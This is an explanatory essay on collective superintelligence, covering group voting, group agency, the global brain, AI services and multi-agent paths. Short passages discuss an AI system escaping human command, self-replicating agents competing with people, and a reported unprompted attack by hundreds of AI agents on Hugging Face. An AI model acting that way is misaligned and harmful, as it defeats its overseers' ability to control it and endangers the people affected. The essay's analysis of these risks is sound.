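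Nobody knows how much a collective gains from extra members. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of their colleagues' work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, as Thorstad argues about research in general. One asked whether science would progress as fast if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The estimate was unpublished and fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either. Under either explanation, though, we should not expect ten times as many researchers to make ten times as many discoveries.

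Quality is harder to get by adding more minds. AISafety.info's article says that 10,000 average physicists probably could not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. A reader objected that human-level minds, if organised cleverly enough, might reproduce the thinking of a greater mind. This is possible in principle, since a brain consists of neurons that understand nothing by themselves, but nobody knows how to organise physicists like that. Bostrom makes the more modest claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three could eventually solve the same problems, even though they differ in what they can do directly. For example, even if a collective of average physicists could never discover relativity, it might build a machine that could.

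### Testing whether a group beats its best member

Bostrom's definition compares a collective with everything that exists today. Researchers who study collective intelligence usually compare a group with its own members. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, put this as a formula. Let fᵢ(x) be what member i produces alone on a task x, and let g be what the group produces when its members interact in some way 𝓘. The group shows collective intelligence when

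g(f₁, …, fₙ, 𝓘) > max fᵢ(x),

that is, when it does better than its best member does alone.

Three people answer a long series of yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time, so the group is right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any of its members.

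If the same people instead picked one member at random to answer each question, the group's expected score would be the average of its members' scores, 70 per cent. That is no better than any of them, so the group would fail.

Voting also fails when one member is much better than the rest. Suppose one person is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent. The average is still 70 per cent. The majority is right about 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than letting the expert answer everything. A group therefore needs to know which members to trust, as well as how to combine their opinions.

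Averaging people's numerical guesses can work better than averaging their scores. If an ox weighs 100 stone and three people guess 90, 95 and 115, their errors cancel and the average is exactly right. If they guess 105, 110 and 130, all three are too high, so the errors don't cancel. The average is 15 stone too high, while the best guess is only 5 too high.

The formula has a problem when the task x is a single question with a right answer. A majority is right only if at least one member is right, so a voting group can never beat its best member on one question. It can beat its best member only over many questions, because different members are right on different questions. The test therefore has to compare average scores over a set of tasks.

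Li and colleagues add that the group must succeed "without a predefined interaction hierarchy or protocol". This condition makes sense for their study of whether collective intelligence appears spontaneously on a social network of AI agents. But it would exclude every company, and also the three voters, since majority voting is a protocol. The inequality without this condition is a better test of what an organised group can do.

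Passing the test is much easier than becoming a superintelligence. Three voters who score 78 per cent pass it, but one well-informed person might still score higher.

### When a group has goals of its own

A group can be very capable without having goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit to set out three conditions for a group to count as an agent. It must have belief-like states that represent how things are, goal-like states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

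List thinks firms, courts, universities, churches and states can meet these conditions. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what such bodies do without attributing goals to them. Economists treat firms as maximising profit, for example, and theorists of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. A crowd of pedestrians does not qualify, because treating it as an agent explains nothing. A strike does not qualify either, even though the strikers cooperate and may share an intention, because the individual workers are still the ones who act.

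A firm's goals can differ from those of its managers because, as List points out, a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product if it is safe, profitable and legal, and take a majority vote on each condition. If each director thinks a different condition fails, each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the board concludes that the product meets all three even though no director believes it does.

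| | Safe? | Profitable? | Legal? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company launches the product even though every director thinks it should not. The decision depends entirely on the directors' beliefs, but nobody could work it out by asking each of them whether to launch.

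List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people instead of electronics as the hardware. Kuipers (2012) goes further and describes corporations as artificial intelligent agents that already exist. He thinks the risks of a singularity or a robot takeover are very small and that how to make corporations behave responsibly deserves more attention. Neither argument shows that corporations are superintelligent. List's conditions set no minimum level of ability, so even a small, badly run charity can meet them.

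### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five systems, using Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence.

| System | One mind or many? | Goals of its own? | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corporation | Many minds, one agent | Yes | No |
| A market | Many | No | No, though it is superhuman at setting some prices |
| The internet with its users | Many | No | No |
| A million copies of one model | Many copies of one design | Only if they are organised around a common aim | Possibly |
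| One model arguing with itself | One | Only those of the model | Only if the model is, with the argument included |

A corporation can do far more than any one employee, but slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retail chain Target. An employee may try to stop the thief, responding as fast as one person can. The company as a whole adds no new thinking at that moment. It did that thinking earlier, over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

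**A market** combines what many people know into a price. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* observes that we dismiss anyone who claims to predict 10 per cent price changes in large companies from public information. The market is better than nearly everybody at that narrow task. The commenter adds that no one knows how to get a market to design a nuclear plant. A market also lacks goals by List's conditions. Its prices can represent something like a belief about the future, but the traders want different things and the market does not act on what the prices show.

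**The internet with its users** is one of Vinge's four paths to superhuman intelligence. Parts of it already pass the test of outperforming their best member. Li and colleagues mention Wikipedia, whose articles draw on more knowledge than any editor has. But the internet as a whole has no common goals, and its users often work at cross purposes. It also cannot be superintelligent yet under Bostrom's definition, because a collective superintelligence must vastly exceed present-day performance, which already includes what people do with the internet.

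**A million copies of one model** is roughly what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, means by a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies share one set of learned parameters, but each may be working on something different and know nothing of the others. Genewein and colleagues note that copies can also start with identical memories and share what they learn at high bandwidth. The more they share, the less it matters whether we count them as a million minds or a single mind, which is the question Vinge raised about where the self ends.

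Copies of a model can work toward different goals even though they have the same parameters. Opposing parties in a lawsuit could each hire a copy, and the two would work against each other. A million copies that follow one plan, divide up the work and correct each other's mistakes would be a group agent in List's sense. Genewein and colleagues imagine both vast collectives of similar agents that cooperate closely and markets of very diverse agents that compete.

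Whether the copies would be superintelligent depends on how good each one is and how they work together. If every copy were better than the best human experts in nearly every field, and much faster, they would need little organisation. Copies about as capable as an average person would have to rely mostly on organisation to be superintelligent as a group. Copying also weakens one advantage of a group, which is that its members make different mistakes. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and every copy makes the same mistakes, a vote among a million copies is also right 70 per cent of the time.

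A lack of AI instances may not be the obstacle to collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for another decade, then for every AI instance developers can run today, they could in principle run more instances than there are people on Earth.

**One model arguing with itself** might write an answer, raise objections and reply to them, or stage a debate between imaginary experts. All the voices come from the same parameters and can read the same text, so it makes sense to call this one mind. The imaginary experts have no goals that outlast the debate. To test whether the debate helps, a researcher would compare it with the same model thinking for just as long without one, because otherwise the extra time might explain any improvement.

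If the researcher ran each expert as a separate copy that saw only the others' messages, the system would become a small version of the data centre. No sharp line divides the two cases, and the important factors in both are how much information the parts share and whether they pursue a single plan.

### Whether institutions already qualify

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he listed "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures" as examples, because they have capabilities that individuals lack. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It’s Social* (2025) adds markets to his list. He sees AI as another way to map and extend human relationships, and thinks that separating AI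 systems from people makes the systems dangerous and less useful.

Weyl explains in more detail than most how a group becomes intelligent. One of his examples is kaizen, a system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories introduced after the Second World War. No factory can teach every worker everything about building a car, so managers had to choose what each worker needed to know about the wider process to improve their own step. Weyl also stresses common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it together only after a child laughs in public.

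Weyl's standard is too weak to define superintelligence, though. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, and a quiz team can know more than any of its members. If a group is superintelligent whenever it can do something its members can't do alone, almost any cooperating group qualifies, and the term no longer distinguishes the systems that worry Vinge or Bostrom from ordinary teams.

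AI Impacts, a research group, takes a more cautious view in its article. It finds that groups often outperform individuals of similar ability, and suggests this is because members can do the same work in parallel, specialise, teach each other, combine estimates and reject each other's mistakes. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them.

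This evidence comes from small groups doing fairly simple tasks. Some of the groups' advantage may come from having more chances to succeed. If each person solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, four people working independently have a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Adding members does not always help. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. The article leaves open whether any organisation resembles the superintelligences that people fear.

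The same commenter who discussed markets argued that corporations do not qualify as superintelligences. People don't expect to find a better move than a chess program they know is far stronger than they are, but they can often find a better move for a corporation. For example, a corporation's share price may jump when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. AI Impacts replied that this kind of superiority is relative, and that corporations could still offer lessons about how to constrain powerful agents in advance. The commenter's test is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require a superintelligence to be free of visible mistakes. But corporations do have the weakness it identifies, and can continue for years with errors that many individuals recognise.

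Long before he defined collective superintelligence, Bostrom rejected institutions as examples of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that companies and the scientific community "are not intellects" and that they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. According to *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, the AI-safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser similarly objected that organisations are less versatile than people. The essay itself argues that organisations do have intelligence, because economists can model their preferences and because organisations are very effective at changing the world.

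A company can send an employee to have the conversation, so it is as versatile as the people it hires. But on short tasks like this, it performs only as well as that employee. It has an advantage only when it has time to divide the work. That advantage is enough to make it collectively intelligent, but Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to be superior in many very general domains.

The dispute is partly about what the term means. Bostrom's 2014 definition measures collectives against the early twenty-first century, though he accepts that humanity today might approach superintelligence by Stone Age standards. Weyl's examples fail by definition, because a present institution is itself a present cognitive system and so cannot vastly exceed all of them. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, which also excludes Weyl's examples.

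Whether institutions count as superintelligent is partly a question of wording, but the answer also affects what they can teach us about AI. If they are close enough to superintelligence, centuries of constitutions, courts and company law are evidence about how to control it. They do provide some evidence, particularly about what happens when an organisation pursues goals that its members don't share. But AI Impacts notes that people cannot separate their minds from their bodies as a computer can separate software from hardware, so methods that confine people may not confine a program. A company also cannot copy its best engineer overnight, which may help explain why companies improve themselves without causing an intelligence explosion. List adds that a group agent can act only if some of its members do, while an AI system may need little or no human help once it is running. An order fails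 if every official refuses to carry it out, but this check might be lost if AI systems replaced the officials.

### How a system is built and who commands it

These definitions leave open who controls the system. A system is unitary if it works as one mind, and collective if it consists of many intellects that exchange information. People control a system if they have the power to decide what it does and to prevent others from deciding. Either kind of system can be controlled by a few people or by many.

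| | Few people command it | Many people command it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unitary** | A company builds one superintelligent model, and its chief executive alone decides what it does | A state builds one superintelligent model, and an elected parliament decides what it does |
| **Collective** | A million copies in a data centre cooperate on whatever the chief executive orders | Millions of people each direct their own agent, the agents cooperate, and nobody can direct them all |

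People can take part in a collective without commanding it. List distinguishes people who carry out a group's decisions, people who authorise those decisions, and people who design the organisation. A corporation may have 100,000 employees in the first role while one shareholder with a majority of the votes appoints the board, so that very few people command the collective.

An AI system may also escape human command. It commands itself if it decides what it does and can stop people from changing its mind, whether it is one mind or a million cooperating copies.

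Who controls the system can change while the system stays the same. If a parliament took over the company's data centre and started setting its tasks, the million copies would answer to an electorate instead of one person, and nobody would have to change how they work or talk to each other. If a general then seized the building and the passwords, the copies would answer to one person again.

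## The arguments that superintelligence will be distributed

Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to be a collective, and several writers have offered reasons to expect one. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, expects superhuman intelligence to arise in the network of people and machines that the internet connects. The engineer Eric Drexler expects it to take the form of a large set of AI services. Evans and colleagues expect a society of people and AI agents, and researchers at Google DeepMind regard groups of agents as one plausible route among several. They all think better organisation can make a system more intelligent even when none of its parts improves, but they say much less about who would do the organising.

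### The global brain

The global brain is the idea that people and machines joined by the internet form one planetary information-processing system. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces it to writers who saw society as a living thing and to others who wanted a universal store of knowledge. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, from around 2000, credits Heylighen, Johan Bollen and Ben Goertzel with the first concrete proposals for making the internet work more like a brain.

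The argument starts from the premise that knowledge is scattered among people with different skills and experiences. According to the FAQ, nobody can attend to more than a few dozen messages a day. Most problems therefore never reach the person best placed to solve them. A network that sent each problem to the right person would solve more problems with the same people.

Heylighen calls this process challenge propagation. *Challenge Propagation* defines a challenge as a phenomenon that makes an agent act, and an agent can be a person or a machine. For example, a farmer might post a photograph of a diseased leaf. A neighbour recognises the fungus but doesn't know the cure, and asks a chemist. The chemist knows a cure but not whether it is legal, and asks an official. The problem changes at each step, and nobody has to understand all of it.

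How well this works depends on how people direct problems to each other. Suppose only one person in 1,000 can solve a problem. If people pass it on at random, never to the same person twice, it takes about 500 tries on average. If each person can tell which tenth of the remaining people to send it to, three steps are enough, so the network performs better even though the people in it are no cleverer.

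Bollen and Heylighen proposed that the web should learn such links from its users. They borrowed a rule from neuroscience, that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession. If a reader opened two pages within a short time, the website would strengthen the link between them or create one, and it would hide rarely used links. Heylighen's *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* extends the idea to the economy, with a network that treats problems as demands and opportunities as offers, and matches them without money.

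The network also depends on people making different choices, because if everybody made the same ones, it would be no more intelligent than one person. The FAQ gives the example of an ant colony that would starve if its ants only ever followed existing trails and the food at the end of those trails ran out.

According to the FAQ, everyone who takes part controls the global brain, much as consumers control a market through what they buy. The FAQ adds that the network would cease to exist if people stopped using it, and that an international body representing all users, like the consortium that sets standards for the web, could change the rules when something went wrong.

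However, the FAQ also predicts that people who stay out will fall so far behind that they will have to join. If so, being able to leave gives each person little power. Everyone acting together could shut the network down, but anyone who left alone would fall behind. The comparison with a market has a similar problem, because a market gives more influence to people with more money.

The FAQ describes a centralised version, in which one database, like a search engine's, records how millions of people browse. It calls this a short-term solution that fits poorly with the idea of a global brain. But the database would learn from the same people in the same way, and one company would own the result. The mechanism does not require the people who supply the knowledge to control how the network uses it.

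### Why Heylighen thinks an isolated mind would stall

Heylighen also argues that a single machine could not make itself superintelligent. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his reply to Chalmers, holds that intelligence depends on a constant exchange with the outside world through senses and movement. A mind confined to a computer would lack this exchange, so superhuman intelligence could arise only in a network of people, computers and other technologies.

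Heylighen (2026) returned to the argument in August, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, programming and proving theorems, but argues that most decisions concern things like markets, weather and other people, where reliable information is scarce. A machine that works on its own program can make better use of the information it has, but cannot learn facts about the world that its data do not contain. Somebody has to collect those facts, using instruments and some idea of what is worth looking for. Heylighen thinks people do this best together, with help from AI.

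Coin tosses illustrate the point about information. If the only evidence about a coin is 100 tosses, the best estimate of how often it lands heads has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, however intelligent the person making the estimate. Halving that margin takes 400 tosses in total. Heylighen uses the example of crime. Statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has the data.

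He adds that language models got a one-time boost from human writing. Billions of people took thousands of years to turn their experience into the texts that developers train these models on, and the models have now absorbed most of that experience. Neural networks can still find patterns that people have missed, such as in the molecular causes of cancer, but only if someone collects good data.

This argument works well against a mind that improves itself in isolation, but poorly against a single mind with many connections to the outside world. One company could own laboratories, robots and telescopes, and its model could also learn from conversations with a billion customers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that interactions on that scale might help developers produce better training data. Such a system would get the outside information that Heylighen says it needs while remaining a single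 system with one owner.

The argument is also weaker for AI research than for most other work. Much of that research consists of running programs, so a data centre can produce new evidence about AI without anyone collecting data elsewhere. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Waiting for large experiments to finish would slow the loop but not stop it. Heylighen's limit would matter much more once the resulting system had to cure a disease or manage an economy.

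Heylighen's second argument is based on what AI researchers call the frame problem. No mind can examine every possible consequence of its actions. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Living things cope because they have many partly conflicting values, such as hunger and fear, that direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen concludes that a machine devoted to one goal would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. But his figure rules out only perfect play, which no superintelligence needs. Chess programs have one goal and cannot examine all those sequences either, yet they beat every human player.

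The limits Heylighen describes for an isolated machine also apply to his own alternative, the global brain. It would have more data, but it could not predict an individual crime either. However, Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, predicted that the global brain's abilities would extend far beyond ours.

His 2026 paper assumes that today's AI systems have no goals of their own and pursue those of their users. He therefore dismisses the fear that they will try to overpower humanity, except in the case of agents that can reproduce independently. If the copies varied, those that spread best would become the most common, whether or not they were useful, and they might compete with people for electricity. He advises against giving agents the power to replicate. He does not discuss what happens if a few users control most of the systems,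 which, on his assumption, would then pursue the goals of those few.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind that rationally pursues its own goals. That picture began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler prefers to start with the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform.

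His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, show how he gets from there to superintelligence. AI systems will be able to do more and more human tasks. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks", so AI systems can take over those tasks too, including the ones that improve AI. The technology then improves itself recursively, and the range of services grows until it covers nearly everything people want done.

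*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results on a specific task, using bounded resources and bounded time. A translation service, for example, receives a document, translates it and stops. It might translate better than any human without having any plans beyond completing the translation.

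In Drexler's scheme, general intelligence comes from the ability to produce new services on demand, not from any one service or a collection of them, such as translation, tax advice and chemistry. If no service covers some rare language, a development service could collect texts, train a translator and test it. Drexler writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". Recursive improvement would also be spread across services. One might propose a new training method while others write the code and measure the results. AI would keep getting better without any service rewriting itself or wanting AI to improve. Drexler does not deny that people will build agents, but in a passage quoted in an encyclopedia entry by Pablo (2022), he calls them one class of "service-providing products" and says that progress does not depend on them.

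Four years later, Drexler thought the framework still fitted AI development quite well, though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. It fits the products better than the technology behind them. People buy translation, programming and legal research as separate services, but one general model can perform all three. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because each specialist is a general model with different instructions. Thousands of services may therefore depend on a single model and its owner.

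Some customers will also want work without clear limits. A bounded service can translate a shopkeeper's catalogue, but a shopkeeper who wants to get rich might prefer an agent told to earn as much as it can. Drexler's slides call the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Developers could choose to sell only bounded services, but the technology does not require this, and a competitor might sell the agent.

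If no single agent runs the services, there is no machine with a grand plan to fear, and people stay in charge by deciding which services to order. That may well be safer than building one powerful agent, but it leaves open which people are in charge. Whoever owned the service that develops all the others could decide which services exist and who may buy them.

In lectures in Lisbon in 2024, the philosopher Susan Schneider raised a different worry, which she calls the AI megasystem control problem. She worries that different companies' services might organise themselves into larger systems that nobody designed and that people can't easily understand. Methods for making one AI system behave well might not work on the combination. For example, two services could each stay within their limits while each one's output kept triggering the other.

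### The argument from earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of group rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups more than with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the whole economy, but the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

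Evans and colleagues think AI continues this series. Developers train language models on what people have written, much of it to one another, so the models absorb the results of thousands of years of social life. Evans and colleagues also cite their own finding that models reason better when they hold something like a debate with themselves. They conclude that developers will get more powerful AI by building richer societies than by building one huge machine.

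In the mechanism Evans and colleagues describe, an agent that meets a hard problem copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines the answers. A copy that gets stuck can do the same, so the group grows while the problem requires it and shrinks afterwards. Disagreement among the copies exposes mistakes. People take part as well, sometimes with one person directing many agents and sometimes with many people and agents working together. Evans and colleagues expect that eight billion people will eventually interact with trillions of agents.

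The history is less one-sided than they suggest. Their evidence about primates comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who hypothesized that primates in larger groups evolved larger brains. A larger brain is an improvement to the individual, even if social life made it worth having. Writing and bureaucracy are better examples, since they changed what people could do within a few thousand years, too quickly for brains to change much.

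Another problem is what counts as a society. If an agent that copies itself is one, then so are 10,000 copies of a company's model working on that company's project. Most people who fear a single superintelligence would fear that system just as much. Evans and colleagues are probably right that a powerful AI system will have many interacting parts, but on this broad definition, the claim rules out very little.

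To address control, they propose institutions with defined roles. A court can function whoever the judge and lawyers are, because everyone knows what each role requires, and they hope similar roles will keep billions of agents in order. They also want AI systems in different institutions to check one another. These are proposals, and the history is no guarantee that people will carry them out. Although many scribes may have kept the grain accounts, the accounts were most useful to whoever ran the granary.

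### The multi-agent path

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They describe four paths from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithms, groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They expect progress on several paths at once and do not predict that groups of agents will reach ASI first.

On the multi-agent path, many AI systems at about the human level combine into a group that can solve problems none of them could solve alone. Each agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so dividing a large problem among many agents lets the group handle more of it. Agents with different training or tools can also make up for one another's weaknesses. If individual systems stopped improving near the human level, perhaps because they had learned to think mainly in human concepts, a group of them could still continue to improve.

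Such a group might be a fully automated corporation, which could be a group agent in List's sense. Alternatively, agents might trade in a market, where prices and auctions direct work to whichever agent does it best. The market as a whole might then find solutions that no participant understood. A corporation's owners can control it by replacing its management, whereas a market may have millions of owners and no management. Genewein and colleagues think the useful question is which arrangement will arise in which situation, and how people can influence this. They admit that nobody understands well how such large systems behave.

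*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, concerns an earlier stage. Its hypothesis is that general ability may first appear across a group of narrower agents, before any single system has it. One agent might be good at law, another at programming and another at negotiating with suppliers. None could run a business alone, but together they might be able to. Drexler thinks general ability could come from services without any general agent, while this hypothesis is about whether a group of agents has general ability before a single agent does. General ability would be harder to notice if it appeared this way. A developer who tested each agent separately might find nothing unusual, and if the agents belonged to different companies, there might be no company that could see what they were able to do together.

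The hypothesis is most plausible if agents remain narrow. Today's leading models already handle law, programming and negotiation to some extent, and the specialists in a group are often copies of one such model. The group can still fill gaps in each copy's abilities, but it can add less as individual models become more general.

### How cooperative self-improvement differs from adding agents

The more agents a group has, the more time each one spends coordinating with the others. Suppose each agent spends a thousandth of its time dealing with each of the others. A hundred agents lose about 10 per cent of their time and do the work of 90, while 500 lose half their time and do the work of 250. Beyond that, adding agents reduces the total work done, and 900 agents do the work of about 91. Better organisation would raise the limit, for instance by letting most agents ignore each other, but a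 group with a fixed budget would still run out of computing power.

In cooperative self-improvement, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, savings from specialisation pay for more specialisation:

1. Agents divide the work, and each becomes more efficient at its own part.
2. The group now needs less computing power for the same work.
3. It uses what it has saved to run more agents.
4. A larger group has room for narrower specialists, who save still more.

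Suppose a group has enough computing power for 1,000 agents, and specialisation reduces what each one needs by 10 per cent. The same computing power now supports 1,111 agents. If the larger group reduces the requirement by another 10 per cent, it supports 1,235, and after ten such rounds about 2,870. But if the savings shrink quickly from round to round, growth levels off, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, so a group can stall just as a single mind can.

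Genewein and colleagues distinguish this process from two other kinds of recursive improvement. In one, AI systems design better successors, which resembles genetic evolution. In the other, they leave behind useful tools, proofs and texts, which resembles culture. To show how culture differs from cooperation, they use the example of Albert Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity, even with all the right textbooks, if he had spent his days hunting and farming instead of relying on other people to grow his food.

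AI systems may not need to specialise the way people do. A person may take ten years to become a surgeon and another ten to become a lawyer, so it makes sense for two people to learn one profession each. A general model can switch from medicine to law in the time it takes to read a new instruction. Genewein and colleagues report that groups of AI agents today often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, and they see arguments both for and against this continuing.

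### What copying and fast communication change

People exchange ideas slowly and cannot copy their minds, and human groups organise themselves around these limits. AI systems largely lack them, which weakens the argument that the next leap in intelligence will be distributed because past ones were.

A chief executive with 100,000 employees would need about 42 working weeks to give each of them one minute, so companies rely on managers. If each manager can supervise ten people, the company needs five levels of management. If each level loses 10 per cent of the message it receives, 59 per cent of the original arrives. If each manager could supervise 1,000 people, two levels would be enough and 81 per cent would arrive. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive, or an AI politician, that could in a fairly literal sense talk to every employee or voter. Large organisations would then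 have less need to delegate decisions to people lower down who know the local facts, because those facts could reach the top.

Copying removes another reason for delegating. A company can't be sure that a new manager shares its founder's aims or knows what the founder knows. The AI agents in a group could all be copies of one agent, with the same knowledge and, if their training worked as intended, the same aims. Genewein and colleagues think such groups might work well under central planning, which has often failed among people, partly because planners lacked information.

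AI systems can also become more intelligent in a way that our ancestors could not. People could not redesign their own brains, and biological evolution was slow, so they became more capable mostly through culture and cooperation. Developers can change an AI system's design directly and quickly. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that this kind of improvement could be much more important for AI than it has been for people. Working in groups was the fastest way for humans to advance, but this is weaker evidence about a kind of mind that can improve in other ways.

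### The best reply to this objection

Defenders of distributed intelligence can reply that faster communication does not make attention unlimited. If a million copies of an AI each wrote 1,000 words a day and shared everything, each would have to read a billion words a day. The copies would do better to divide into teams, decide what to pass on and let most messages go unread. Fast communication lets a group grow larger before it needs teams, but a large enough group still needs them.

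They can also reply that sharing everything would make the group less useful, since copies that make the same mistakes cannot correct one another. Genewein and colleagues say that collective intelligence in human organisations seems to depend on diversity as well as parallel work, and they consider it an open question how much similar models can gain from working together. A developer could train the copies differently or give them different experiences. But the more the copies differed, the less the developer could rely on them to agree, and the more the group would resemble the societies that Evans and colleagues describe.

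These are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to have many parts that do not all know the same things, but they give no reason to expect control of it to be shared. A company can divide a million copies of an AI into teams, train them to disagree about chemistry and still decide what all of them work on.

Heylighen's point about outside data is a better reason to expect control to be distributed, though he does not use it that way. Much of the information that would be useful to an AI system belongs to somebody. Hospitals hold medical records, manufacturers know why their machines break down, and governments keep secrets from each other. Faster communication will not remove their reasons for refusing to share, which have nothing to do with how slowly people talk. As long as they refuse, no single system can have all the information, and several of these owners may build their own systems.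 But they may not refuse forever. The FAQ's prediction that outsiders will have to join the network applies to hospitals too. If a hospital can get the best diagnoses only by handing over its records, it will probably do so.

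## What is known about groups of AI agents

Teams of AI agents do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others, depending largely on whether the work can be divided into parts. Controlled experiments have used small teams of models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have also studied a social network of more than a million AI agents, most of which ignore each other. The clearest case of hundreds of agents working together was an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which nobody had told them to carry out.

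Studies of human groups are the usual starting point. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a range of tasks and found that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. They explained this by a general factor of collective intelligence, similar to the general factor behind individual IQ scores. Li and colleagues report that this factor depended more on members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on individual ability. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about zero between the factor and members' average IQ.

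Other psychologists disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled data on more than 1,300 groups, found the general factor again, and concluded that how a group works together matters more than its members' skill. A general factor only shows that some groups are reliably better than others, and a good group may still not outperform its best member.

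### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues base part of their case for a social intelligence explosion on a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. In that study, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the working and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, setting one view against another, and reconciling them.

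After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. Gemini divided the reasoning into separate voices and identified five in one chemistry problem, including a sceptical one that kept checking the assumptions.

In a test of whether it could tell voices apart, Gemini read transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four, so it can separate real people fairly well. But this doesn't show that a model's written reasoning contains separate thinkers, because one person who keeps changing their mind in writing may also look like several speakers.

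The causal evidence comes from a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Out of 32,768 features, they chose one that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

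This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation is the reason. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the 28-point gain came from something particular to the surprise feature. With that feature strengthened, the model also checked its results about six more times per puzzle. Someone doing sums alone gets the same benefit from thinking "oh, that's wrong" and checking again.

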